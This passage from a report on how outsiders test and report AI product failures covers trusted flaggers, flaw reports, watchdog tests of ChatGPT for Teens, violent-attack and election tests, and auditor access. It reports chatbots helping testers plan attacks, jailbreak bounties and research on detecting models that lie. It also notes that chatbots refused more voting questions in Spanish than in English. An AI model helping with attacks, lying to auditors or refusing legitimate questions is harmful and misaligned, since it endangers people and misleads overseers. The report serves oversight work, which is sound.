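An organisation applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, in the country where it is based. It must show that it has expertise in finding a particular kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works carefully and objectively. A successful applicant can then send notices to platforms across the EU. Each notice should identify the content precisely and explain why it is illegal. Platforms must deal with these notices before ordinary ones and without undue delay, but the law sets no fixed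 deadline. The platform itself decides whether the content is illegal.

Trusted flaggers must publish a report on their notices every year. If a platform finds that a flagger sends many vague or inaccurate notices, it can complain to the coordinator, which may suspend the flagger during an investigation. The status has no end date, but the coordinator must withdraw it from a group that no longer meets the conditions. Under *Article 22* of the DSA, the coordinator must first give the group a chance to respond and fix the problem.

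By 6 November 2026, regulators had designated 90 trusted flaggers in 22 of the EU's 27 member states, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child-protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, consumer organisations and fact-checkers, but also copyright holders, private anti-piracy firms and a few public bodies, such as financial regulators that report scams. So only some are civil-society organisations, and a film studio's piracy complaint can have the same priority as a hotline's report of child abuse.

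The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* justifies giving trusted flaggers' notices priority by saying that experts' notices should be more accurate than an average user's. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, points out that its members hear directly from victims of fraud and investigate markets themselves, so they can recognise a new scam early.

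The groups themselves pay for much of this. *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) takes its title from a complaint made in interviews with representatives of seven trusted flaggers about their first year or so in the role. During the DSA negotiations, 21 organisations that already reported to platforms under voluntary schemes had warned in the Media Diversity Institute's *Statement from Trusted Flaggers on the Digital Services Act negotiations* that the reporting duties could keep groups like them out of the role. A small anti-racism charity can't pass the cost of the paperwork on to clients, as an anti-piracy firm can.

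### Objections to trusted flaggers

Digital-rights groups mostly accept the scheme but worry about how platforms will respond to it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group, and ARTICLE 19, which defends free expression worldwide, commented on it in July 2026. Their *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026) warns that platforms may check a trusted flagger's notice less thoroughly than others. A moderator with a long queue has little reason to doubt an official expert, so someone could lose a post because a private organisation thought it was illegal.

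They also point out that a post can be illegal in one member state and legal in another. A German group may be right that a post breaks German law, but that is a poor reason to remove it in Ireland. The two organisations also want to protect voluntary schemes such as Meta's. If platforms concentrate on the groups they owe a legal duty to, groups outside the EU or without the official status could find it even harder to get an answer. That would hurt the Ethiopian partners in Internews's review, who already wait longest.

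Platforms could provide some of the missing evidence by publishing how many of these notices they reject. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, investors, academics and human-rights groups, asks for this in its *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers*, with separate figures for government bodies. A low rejection rate could mean either that the notices are excellent or that platforms approve them without checking. To tell which, someone independent would need to check a sample of the removed posts.

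EFF and ARTICLE 19 object most strongly to law-enforcement authorities becoming trusted flaggers, and want regulators to refuse them the status as a general rule. A government that wants content removed can issue a formal order, which comes with legal safeguards. As a trusted flagger, a government body could request the same removal without those safeguards, and a platform might still treat the request as an order.

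On 27 October 2026, the European Commission proposed new powers for Frontex, the EU's border agency. Frontex would set up a centre to monitor public posts about topics such as people-smuggling and unauthorised border crossings. The centre would report illegal content to platforms and apply to become a trusted flagger. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order a platform to remove content or hand over information about a user. The Commission argues that smugglers organise crossings on social media, and that platforms would still decide for themselves how to respond to Frontex's notices.

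*European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* (Gullo, 2026) reports that EFF and 27 other organisations asked the Commission to withdraw these powers. The organisations expect platforms to treat a notice from Frontex as if it were an order, because Frontex could then request a real one. The centre would also monitor disinformation, much of which is legal.

Five months earlier, the Commission had advised against something very similar. Its draft guidelines on trusted flaggers, published on 29 May 2026, recommend that authorities with the power to order removals should not also be trusted flaggers. That wording would not quite cover Frontex, which could only ask others to issue an order. But the draft's reason, that platforms need to be able to tell a notice from an order, applies equally to Frontex. The critics have the better argument. None of the 90 current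 flaggers is a law-enforcement body or an EU agency, so accepting Frontex would change the character of the scheme.

The guidelines may not decide the matter, because they are not binding. The Commission took comments on them until 10 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but had not done so when Jahangir wrote about the dispute in mid-November.

### Why chatbots need a different kind of report

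Reports through both channels start with a link to a post, and deleting that post solves at least part of the problem. A trusted flagger can report an AI-generated image the same way once somebody has posted it on a platform, but this method works badly for an answer that a chatbot gives to one person.

As the health charities found with AI Overviews, an AI answer can change each time someone asks. It is also private, with no public address where others could find it, and the user may not want to share a conversation about their health. Deleting the answer achieves very little because the fault lies in the model, its instructions or the web pages it draws on, and the next person who asks will get a similar answer.

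The EU's scheme is also limited to illegal content on online platforms, which publish what their users post. A private conversation with a chatbot isn't published this way, and a wrong range for a liver test probably isn't illegal.

A useful report about a chatbot has to describe the fault, the conditions under which it appears and how often it occurs. Software companies have long received similar reports about security holes. Many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report a hole privately. The company then has some time to fix the hole before the finder publishes the details.

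*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a paper by specialists in software security, machine learning, law and policy, proposes extending this practice. It recommends that outsiders use a standard flaw report, a structured description of a repeatable fault in an AI model or product. Flaws can involve safety, discrimination or privacy as well as security. The paper also recommends that AI companies accept reports on all these subjects and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue good-faith testers or close their accounts.

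The invented report below is a simplified version of what they have in mind. In it, an epilepsy charity has heard from callers that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about missed tablets.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Epilepsy charity; contact is its senior nurse |
| System and dates | Free web version of the chatbot, tested 3–5 November |
| Fault | Advises people who missed last night's epilepsy tablet to take a double dose in the morning |
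| How to reproduce it | Start a new conversation with memory switched off and ask one of the four questions attached |
| Results | Dangerous advice in 14 of 40 conversations, but in only 1 of 40 when the question named the medicine |
| Expected answer | Don't double the dose; check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist |
| Company rule broken | Published policy against dangerous medical advice |
| Who could be harmed | People with epilepsy, some of them seriously |
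| Known harm | None; two callers had received the advice |
| Other products | No dangerous answers in 40 conversations with a competitor's chatbot |
| Publication | Planned in 60 days |

The results are the most important part. The chatbot failed in 14 of 40 conversations (35%). An engineer who tried the question once would have a 65% chance of seeing a safe answer and might conclude that the charity was mistaken. With ten tries, the chance of missing the fault drops to about 1%. The chatbot also did much better when the question named the medicine, which gives the engineer an idea of where to look.

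The company can repeat the same conversations after changing the product. If forty repeats all produce safe answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%, so the company should run a few hundred for a serious fault. It can also search its records for similar questions to estimate how many people have received the unsafe advice.

Forms like this may take a small charity a day or more to complete, since they require forty conversations and a careful write-up. A company that demanded this much would miss the early warning from a nurse who has seen one alarming answer. It would do better to accept a rough report and have its own staff run the repetitions. Some Trusted Partners asked Meta for a template, while others preferred to send a plain email. Companies are also reasonably concerned about volume, since a person with an AI agent could now produce hundreds of tidy but worthless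 reports in an afternoon. A partner channel for groups with a good record would help, but the company would again have to decide which groups to admit.

### Which AI companies accept such reports?

AI companies have mostly built their formal programmes around security. When OpenAI launched its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' answers. It explained that these are often not separate bugs that can be fixed directly, and referred people to a feedback form. Google took a similar view when it introduced a bounty for faults in its AI products in October 2025, asking people to report harmful content through the products' feedback buttons.

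The companies are right that an engineer can't fix a tendency to flatter users the way they would fix a hole in a login page, so the companies have good reason not to promise a quick repair or a cash reward. But the difficulty of fixing such problems doesn't justify giving a medical charity the same report button as everyone else, because the charity's report may need a clinician to read it and a researcher to investigate it.

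Some bounty programmes cover more than conventional security. Since 2024, Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that reliably get around Claude's safeguards on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI offered similar rewards in 2025 for jailbreaks involving biological risks. In March 2026, it opened a safety bounty for certain kinds of misuse that don't count as security vulnerabilities, with an emphasis on AI agents. These programmes suit skilled testers who try to break safeguards. The epilepsy charity asked an ordinary question and got a bad answer, so it would probably end up using the feedback form.

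A partner organisation that hears nothing back can turn to a public record. The AI Incident Database, which supplied the 480 cases in the first chapter, takes submissions from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from the news. Both can show whether something similar has happened before. But they focus on events that caused harm or nearly did, and they depend heavily on press coverage, so a fault that a charity catches before anyone gets hurt may never appear in them.

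These databases also don't ensure that reports reach the right company. A single fault can affect the developer of a model and dozens of businesses with products built on it, and a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on its competitors' models too. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose a coordination centre that would receive flaw reports and pass them on to every company concerned. The epilepsy charity could then write one report without knowing which model each pharmacy's chatbot runs on.

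## How watchdogs test AI products from outside

The epilepsy charity in the last chapter asked a chatbot a few similar questions in forty conversations. Larger watchdogs use hundreds or thousands of prompts, often in a persona test, in which researchers pose as a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old. They have only black-box access, meaning they can use the product and see its answers but not its internals, logs or safeguards. A persona test can show how a chatbot answers a researcher posing as a teenager, but not how many real teenagers get a similar answer.

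### From scenario to score

*ChatGPT for Teens*, an October 2026 assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, is the fullest recent example of the method. The Institute is part of Common Sense Media, the child-safety group mentioned in the first chapter. A watchdog first has to choose which harms to look for. The Institute concentrates on five it calls Red Lines, including suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and delusions that a chatbot might reinforce. It expects a chatbot to point a teenager towards help in at least 95% of the cases that warrant it.

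The group then needs scenarios. To test ChatGPT's alerts to parents, the Institute invented four teenagers, including a 14-year-old who has lost her mother and lives with an abusive father, and a 16-year-old who hides an eating disorder from her family. Each has a backstory, opening messages and instructions for how her disclosures should deepen. Groups that test factual answers can use real questions instead. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, took its prompts word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). People do type those questions, at least into a search engine, but this method wouldn't produce an hour-long conversation with a distressed 14-year-old.

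How testers set up their accounts can determine what they find. The Institute registered accounts for ages 13 to 17 on free and paid plans, linked some of them to a parent's account, and mostly left the settings at their defaults. ChatGPT never required proof of age. New accounts make a test easier to repeat because no earlier conversations can affect the answers. For the same reason, they are unlike the account of a real teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework since last year.

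Blunt prompts are the easiest to write, but they can make a chatbot look safer than it is. Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots handled explicit statements about suicide better than warning signs scattered through a conversation. When the signs were scattered, the chatbots often settled on a medical explanation or followed a stray detail. Testers also have to choose whether to follow a script or improvise. A script lets them send the same words to several products, or to one product before and after an update. If they improvise, they can react to the chatbot as a teenager would, but no two conversations will be alike.

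A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers should run each prompt more than once. When an Institute tester used "gay" as an insult, ChatGPT joked along on one account, but on another it explained why the word could offend. For its 2025 test *Fake friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) sent ChatGPT the same prompts repeatedly and judged 638 of 1,200 responses harmful.

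Scorers need rules that two people would apply the same way. The Institute's testers recorded whether each answer named a crisis hotline, referred the teenager to a specific professional, mentioned a general medical resource or suggested talking to a trusted adult. Looser criteria can greatly change the result. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed once Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

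Specialists can decide beforehand what a good answer would contain, as well as check the scores. Three psychiatrists marked 201 of the Institute's 390 mental-health prompts in advance as warranting a crisis resource. At least three clinical experts then reviewed the quality of the answers to each prompt. The Institute didn't calculate how often its reviewers agreed. Psychiatrists may disagree about whether a remark about low mood calls for a hotline number, though anyone can see whether an answer includes one. Experts who tested election answers in 2024 dealt with disagreement by voting. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, about half the answers were rated inaccurate by most of their testers.

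Finally, the group asks the company for comment. The Institute sent OpenAI a draft to check for factual errors, but gave it no say over the ratings. OpenAI then told the Institute that alerts don't work until the parent's and teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, which the Institute hadn't known when it ran its tests. Asking earlier would have avoided the problem, but a company that knows a test is coming can prepare for it. A watchdog could reduce that risk by asking how a feature works without saying when or from which accounts it will run the test.

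### ChatGPT for Teens before and after launch

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a collection of settings, instructions and filters that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that OpenAI knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. The Institute had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August. It ran the same prompts again between 25 August and 28 September. The two rounds totalled more than 4,000 prompts. The table gives the results for the 201 prompts that the psychiatrists had marked.

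| Share of answers that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| suggested a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made fewer than three in four of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted, far below the Institute's 95% standard. This rate differed from the one before the launch by three percentage points, which could easily be chance with 201 prompts. The ten-point falls are probably real, but they are only just large enough to rule out chance. The Institute therefore has good evidence that ChatGPT refers too few teenagers to help, and weaker evidence that teen mode made this worse. It also acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed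 the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings might not have caused the differences.

Changes on individual topics were much larger than the averages suggest. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use prompts. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), although the clinicians thought that none of them needed one. Before the launch, almost every answer to a crisis prompt contained a question, often to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13% did. The answers had also become about half as long, so OpenAI may have lost the questions while trying to make ChatGPT more concise.

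Several of ChatGPT's safeguards worked. It generally didn't provide self-harm methods or plans for restricting food. It refused direct requests for sexual or romantic roleplay, though it sometimes acted as a boyfriend or girlfriend when a question assumed it already was one. The clinicians considered much of its crisis advice sound, and the hotlines it named were current.

The most worrying result concerned the alerts OpenAI offers to send a linked parent when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. The Institute's four invented teenagers talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour, but their supposed parents received no alerts. The Institute did get four alerts during its main round of mental-health prompts, which ran for weeks. Two came before the launch,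 three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and two came after the launch, each within an hour.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) takes its headline from the two later alerts. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is better evidence of a failure than that ratio, because a parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, and each new account gave the system another chance to send one.

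The Institute suspects that alerts depend on how much sensitive conversation an account has accumulated, rather than on how serious any one message is. Its results fit that theory, but they also fit others, because the accounts that produced alerts were on paid plans and had been in use for some time, while those that produced none were free and new. One alert also came from a test on 28 August, three days after the second round began, which left little time to build up the weeks of history that the Institute describes. A better test would be to link an account, use it only for homework for a month, and then have the invented teenager disclose a crisis. The Institute hasn't tried this, but it expects she would be no better protected.

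### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI, which helps to fund Common Sense Media, rejected the findings. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), it said that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were active. OpenAI explained to Tech Times UK that when a parent asks to link accounts, it checks the parent's identity so that a stranger can't link to someone else's child, and that this sometimes takes several hours. For accounts that are already linked, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour.

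The identity checks are sensible, and the objection weakens the test, because the Institute concedes that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours. It says others had been linked for longer, and Fowler (2026), writing for the Institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports failures "well beyond that window". But the Institute hasn't said how many accounts had been linked for longer. The number matters because, if alerts worked half the time, the chance that none of the properly linked accounts would trigger one is about 3% with five accounts and 25% with two.

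The Institute had some warning of the problem. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* mentions that another nonprofit, the Family Online Safety Institute, had found delays in OpenAI's earlier parental controls when it tested them with a simulated teenager in November 2025. Parents had less warning, since OpenAI added the three-hour wait to its help page only after reviewing the Institute's draft. Because the Institute didn't leave the new accounts alone for a day before testing them, it hasn't proved that alerts fail on every new account. But a parent who linked accounts in the early evening could have gone to bed believing that the alerts were on when they weren't.

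OpenAI's second objection is that the Institute mistook a design choice for a fault. Study mode gives hints instead of answers, and a parent can set Study Hours during which new chats start in that mode. The Institute's testers could leave that mode by slightly rewording their message, and ChatGPT then did all their homework. OpenAI confirmed that this is intentional and said it had consulted education experts and teenagers about the design (Fried, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*). OpenAI has the better argument, because its help page accurately describes Study Hours as controlling how new chats start, so the Institute is objecting to the design. The finding is still useful to parents, since it shows that Study Hours won't stop a teenager who wants the answer.

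Homework reminders, a related feature meant to redirect teenagers to Study mode when they tried to take a shortcut, did less than OpenAI had suggested. With Study mode off, a reminder appeared in 91% of the Institute's runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment every time, up from about 80% before the launch. However, the testers were determined to get the answer, and a real teenager might sometimes follow the reminder.

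The third objection is potentially the strongest. OpenAI says its own data, which cover far more conversations, show that ChatGPT displayed more hotline resources to under-18s during the same period. Both sides could be right if real teenagers ask about drugs more often than the Institute's prompts did, because the improvement on that subject could then outweigh the sharp drop on depression. But the increase could also have happened because more teenagers were using ChatGPT, or because it was offering hotlines to people who had only asked about ADHD. To rebut the Institute, OpenAI would have to publish the share of teenagers needing a hotline who were given one. The Institute says OpenAI has published no safety data for individual features.

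The assessment left out some features that teenagers use, including voice mode, image generation and group chats. It also left out the settings that make ChatGPT sound warmer or friendlier, even though the Youth AI Safety Institute had itself asked whether those settings blur the line between a tool and a person.

### "Killer Apps"

CCDH and the broadcaster CNN tested more products in less depth for *Killer Apps*, a report published in March 2026. In November and December 2025, their researchers posed as teenagers planning violent attacks and talked to ten chatbots. The 18 scenarios included school shootings, political assassinations and the bombing of synagogues. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the prompts included signs that the user might be dangerous, such as racist or antisemitic remarks. These clues are essential to the test because some answers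 would be harmless without them. ChatGPT, for example, provided maps of a school campus, which a parent might also need.

The researchers collected 720 responses, 72 from each chatbot. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that about 75% of the responses gave help that an attacker could act on, while 12% discouraged the attack. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time. Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its responses, which accounts for about 55 of the study's roughly 86 discouraging responses. The other nine chatbots together discouraged violence only about 5% of the time.

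The gap between Claude and the rest is too wide to be chance. The smaller gaps mean little, since Perplexity and Meta AI are only two responses apart. The study's 720 responses also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because each chatbot's 72 responses came from only 18 scenarios, and a chatbot that misjudges a scenario once will probably do so again.

Meta told CNN it had taken steps to fix the problem. Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models since the tests. The companies did not dispute the results in these replies, but the changes they described make it hard to know how many of the failures still existed when the report came out. CCDH could find out by running the same scenarios again.

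In its summary, which beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reproduces, CCDH draws the stronger conclusion that the necessary safeguards exist and most companies are choosing not to use them. Claude's results do show that a widely used chatbot can refuse most such requests. But a chatbot that refused every question would get a perfect score on this test, so a fair comparison would also need to count how often each chatbot refuses innocent questions about schools or politics.

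### The voting test

Innovating for the Public Good hired the research firm Dewey Digital to test how AI products answered voters' questions before the American midterm elections of November 2026. By late October the firm had collected 151,872 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions were about 63 close races and included who was likely to win, what the candidates stood for and how to vote.

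The error rates come from a sample of the October answers. On voting logistics, such as deadlines and registration, 13.9% of answers were outdated or wrong about a stated fact. A smaller group, 5.9%, could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step. The second figure is more useful for judging harm, because a wrong detail doesn't always keep someone from voting. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

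Error rates can also leave out people who get no answer, so a chatbot could reduce its error rate by refusing more often. The products failed to answer 32% of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. "Killer Apps" counted a refusal as a success, but a refusal to tell someone how to register may keep them from voting.

How a group collects answers can also affect the results. Gardner doesn't say whether Dewey Digital put its questions to the public chatbots or used developer interfaces, which let software send questions to a model directly, without opening the chatbot's website.

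The organisers of a 2024 test, writing in the Las Vegas Sun, acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the public chatbots. They used the interfaces anyway, partly because other companies build their own services on them. A developer interface also makes large tests practical, because software can send 150,000 questions that would take too long to type by hand. But it may leave out protections for ordinary users. For example, Anthropic added a banner for election questions in 2024 that was aimed at people using Claude, and software that collects only the text of the answers would presumably miss it.

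A group that tests through a developer interface should therefore also ask the public chatbot a sample of the same questions on the same day, and publish both sets of results. Even if the results differ, those from the developer interface would matter to anyone using a voting guide that another company built on the same model.

### What a failure rate means

The failure rate in these tests is the share of prompts or conversations in which a product behaves harmfully by the tester's criteria. It is easy to misread as the share of real users who come to harm. To get from one to the other, someone has to know how often each situation occurs. For a given period, the expected number of failures is

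**N = (f₁ × p₁) + (f₂ × p₂) + (f₃ × p₃) + ...**

where *f* is how often a situation occurs and *p* is how often the product fails in it. A watchdog can estimate *p* by testing. The company has the records needed to estimate *f*.

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a watchdog tests a chatbot with 50 prompts for each of three situations, and the company knows how many conversations of each kind teenagers have each month.

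| Situation | Conversations a month | Failure rate | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open talk of suicide | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Disordered eating | 40,000 | 60% | 24,000 |
| Low mood | 450,000 | 8% | 36,000 |
| **Total** | **500,000** | | **61,000** |

The watchdog would report an average failure rate of 26%, because it ran the same number of prompts for each situation. The rate in real use is about 12%, because most conversations are about low mood, which the chatbot usually handles well. The watchdog would probably emphasize the 60% failure rate for disordered eating, although more of the failures in real use happen in conversations about low mood.

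Suppose the company then updates the chatbot. Its failure rate drops to 20% for disordered eating but rises to 12% for low mood. The watchdog's average falls from 26% to 14%, which looks like a great improvement, but the number of failed conversations rises to 63,000. The reverse can also happen. A product can do worse in a watchdog's test while the company's own figures improve, as may have happened with ChatGPT's hotlines.

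The watchdog's estimates are also uncertain because it tested only 50 prompts. A failure rate of 8% means four failures, and by the usual statistical standard the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Across 450,000 conversations, that is roughly 14,000 to 85,000 failures. Testing 500 prompts would narrow the range to between 27,000 and 48,000. The watchdog would also struggle to notice the update's effect on low mood. A rise from four failures to six in 50 prompts is hard to distinguish from chance, but here it represents another 18,000 failed conversations a month.

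These ranges assume that the prompts are a fair sample of what teenagers write. If the prompts are unusually blunt, or the invented teenagers unusually persistent, running more of them will narrow the ranges without correcting this bias. The sum also treats all failures alike. A missed referral after open talk of suicide may lead to a death, while someone who mentions a bad week may be fine without one. A company deciding what to repair first should therefore give the 1,000 failures in the top row much more weight than their number alone would justify.

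Companies occasionally publish some of the missing information. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude's website and apps on Election Day were about elections or voting. This figure can't be combined with the one-in-three error rate from the voting test, because it includes questions about candidates as well as deadlines, covers an unusual day, and is a percentage of an unpublished total. Anthropic could estimate how many wrong answers Claude gave about voting logistics by counting the questions on that topic and checking a sample of the answers.

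### The case for testing without prevalence

A watchdog can show that a safeguard doesn't work without knowing how common the harm is. If a smoke alarm stays silent in a room full of smoke, the owner needs to replace it, however rare house fires are. Safeguards exist for situations that most users will never face, so a company can't defend a broken one by pointing out that most conversations go well. Parents also decide whether to let a child use a product based partly on what the company promises. If the promise is false, the company has misled every parent who relied on it, including those whose children never needed the safeguard.

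A watchdog's case is strongest when the company has made a clear promise. OpenAI's launch announcement said that people who "state their age is between 13 and 17" would automatically get the teen version, according to KQED's *Keep Teens Off ChatGPT, Says Youth AI Safety Institute*. The Institute's testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent a week sending about 1,000 prompts on puberty, school lockers and similar subjects. Eventually they told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its answers acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

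OpenAI replied to Fried that it deliberately uses several signals instead of accepting a stated age, that a decision can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. Its objection to the length of the test is fair, and there are good reasons not to reclassify an adult because of one sentence. The announcement may also have referred to the age people give when they sign up, but a parent would reasonably have understood it to mean that a child who told ChatGPT her age would get the teen version. The test exposed that misunderstanding, and OpenAI could correct it without knowing how many 13-year-olds have adult accounts.

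Tests can also show that a company could do better. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that when it made similar disclosures to AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes. ChatGPT has far more users, so false alarms would be a bigger problem for OpenAI. The Institute accepts that OpenAI's system may need to work differently. But OpenAI would have to explain why its alerts need to be slower, and it has the usage data to estimate how many false alarms a faster system would cause.

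## Access to systems and data

Most watchdogs have the same access to AI products as any other user. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, couldn't see the OpenAI records that could have settled the argument over whether ChatGPT now gives distressed teenagers more hotline numbers or fewer. A few technical organisations have begun to work inside AI companies with access close to an employee's.

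### Five levels of access

The invented epilepsy charity, whose callers got dangerous advice about missed tablets, could learn something different at each level.

| Level of access | What the charity could find out | Who has it now |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether someone who asks gets dangerous advice | Anyone, within the terms of service |
| A developer interface | How often it happens across thousands of wordings, and whether a new version does better | Anyone who pays, and some researchers with free credits |
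| A version with safeguards switched off | Whether the model itself gives safe advice or a filter is catching its mistakes | Some specialist evaluators and government institutes |
| Usage logs and internal test results | How many people received the advice, and whether the company knew | The company, and a few outsiders under special agreements |
| Model internals | Why the model goes wrong | The same people, or anyone if the company has released the model for download |

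Companies risk little by letting people test the public product, which is already open to everyone. A developer interface is riskier than it looks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use one to extract a model's training data, copy its abilities into another model or find ways around its safeguards.

Some companies give researchers free credits for these interfaces. Masakhane, an African research community, used OpenAI credits to test how well models handled questions in six African languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published terms of such programmes. Researchers typically had to apply again when their project or credit grant ended, and none of the commercial programmes made public its rules on what researchers may publish.

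The third level matters because a chatbot has several layers of protection. It is trained to refuse some requests, and separate filters may block others. A tester who sees only safe answers can't tell which layer produced them, or what would happen if one failed. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without these protections. Companies have good reason to restrict access to such versions, because a leaked copy could help someone build a weapon. Even a government body can't count on getting a model to test. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

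Usage logs would fill the biggest gap in a watchdog's knowledge because they can show how common a harm is. They also contain conversations about illness, debt and sex that users never agreed to share with a watchdog, but the watchdog wouldn't need to read them. For example, it could give the company a list of questions about missed tablets and ask how many people had asked something similar and what share got a dangerous answer. An auditor with access to the logs could check the company's figures.

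A model's internals include its weights, the numbers that training produces, and its activations, the numbers it computes while composing an answer. Anyone who copied the weights would have most of the product. One solution is a secure environment where auditors can run tests but can't take anything away, and where the company can't see what they test. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried software for this by January 2026, but only on small systems that the public didn't use.

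### When deeper access helps

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job and varied each network's size, how many queries it could make and how much of the model it could see.

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Seeing inside the model reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. This makes sense because the difference is in the model's outputs, so an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

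The second task was to catch a developer who cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw score and inner layers raised their average result by about 0.2, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The third job was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 3,000 conversations but no view of the inner layers scored 0.90 on the same scale, while one with 100 conversations and a view of a single layer scored 0.92. An auditor with both advantages scored 0.98. However, the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. With the most data and the deepest access, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

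Most watchdogs ask questions like the one in the first job, such as what answers people get and whether some people get worse ones. More prompts, more languages and older accounts would probably help them more than a view of the model's inner layers. The experiment is only indirect evidence for this, because the models in the first job were tiny and made artificial predictions from five numbers. The cheating experiment also suggests an advantage of testing from outside. A company could give an auditor a better-behaved model than the one it sells, but a watchdog with an ordinary account tests what customers use.

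Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators deeper access to companies. It says that testing a finished model shortly before release misses dangers that arise while the company is using the model internally, as well as faults in the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from more of this work. Its main concern is that companies may lose control of their models, but its point about procedures also applies to ordinary products. The Youth AI Safety Institute had to guess why ChatGPT sent no alerts to the parents of its fictional teenagers. Someone who could read the alert system's rules and records might have found out in an afternoon, without examining the model's internals.

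### Could advocacy groups use deeper access?

Few advocacy groups could afford a full audit. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that even a limited one, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough audit, with company documents, staff interviews and some access to internals, might cost $1 million or more. Several of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so their estimates are informed, but they also have a stake in auditing.

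Evaluators face limits on access as well as money. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI safety institutes, asking who designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, the data and the access to models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, while Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to notice the errors in Kiswahili had little control over the scoring.

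Poverty doesn't fully explain this division of labour, because Canada's institute didn't run any models either. The arrangement may have suited both countries. Across the African projects, teams that designed their own evaluations but depended on others for the means to run them were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definition of independence. Even so, a charity that a company invites to "contribute scenarios" should ask who will run them, who will score them and whether it may repeat the test next year.

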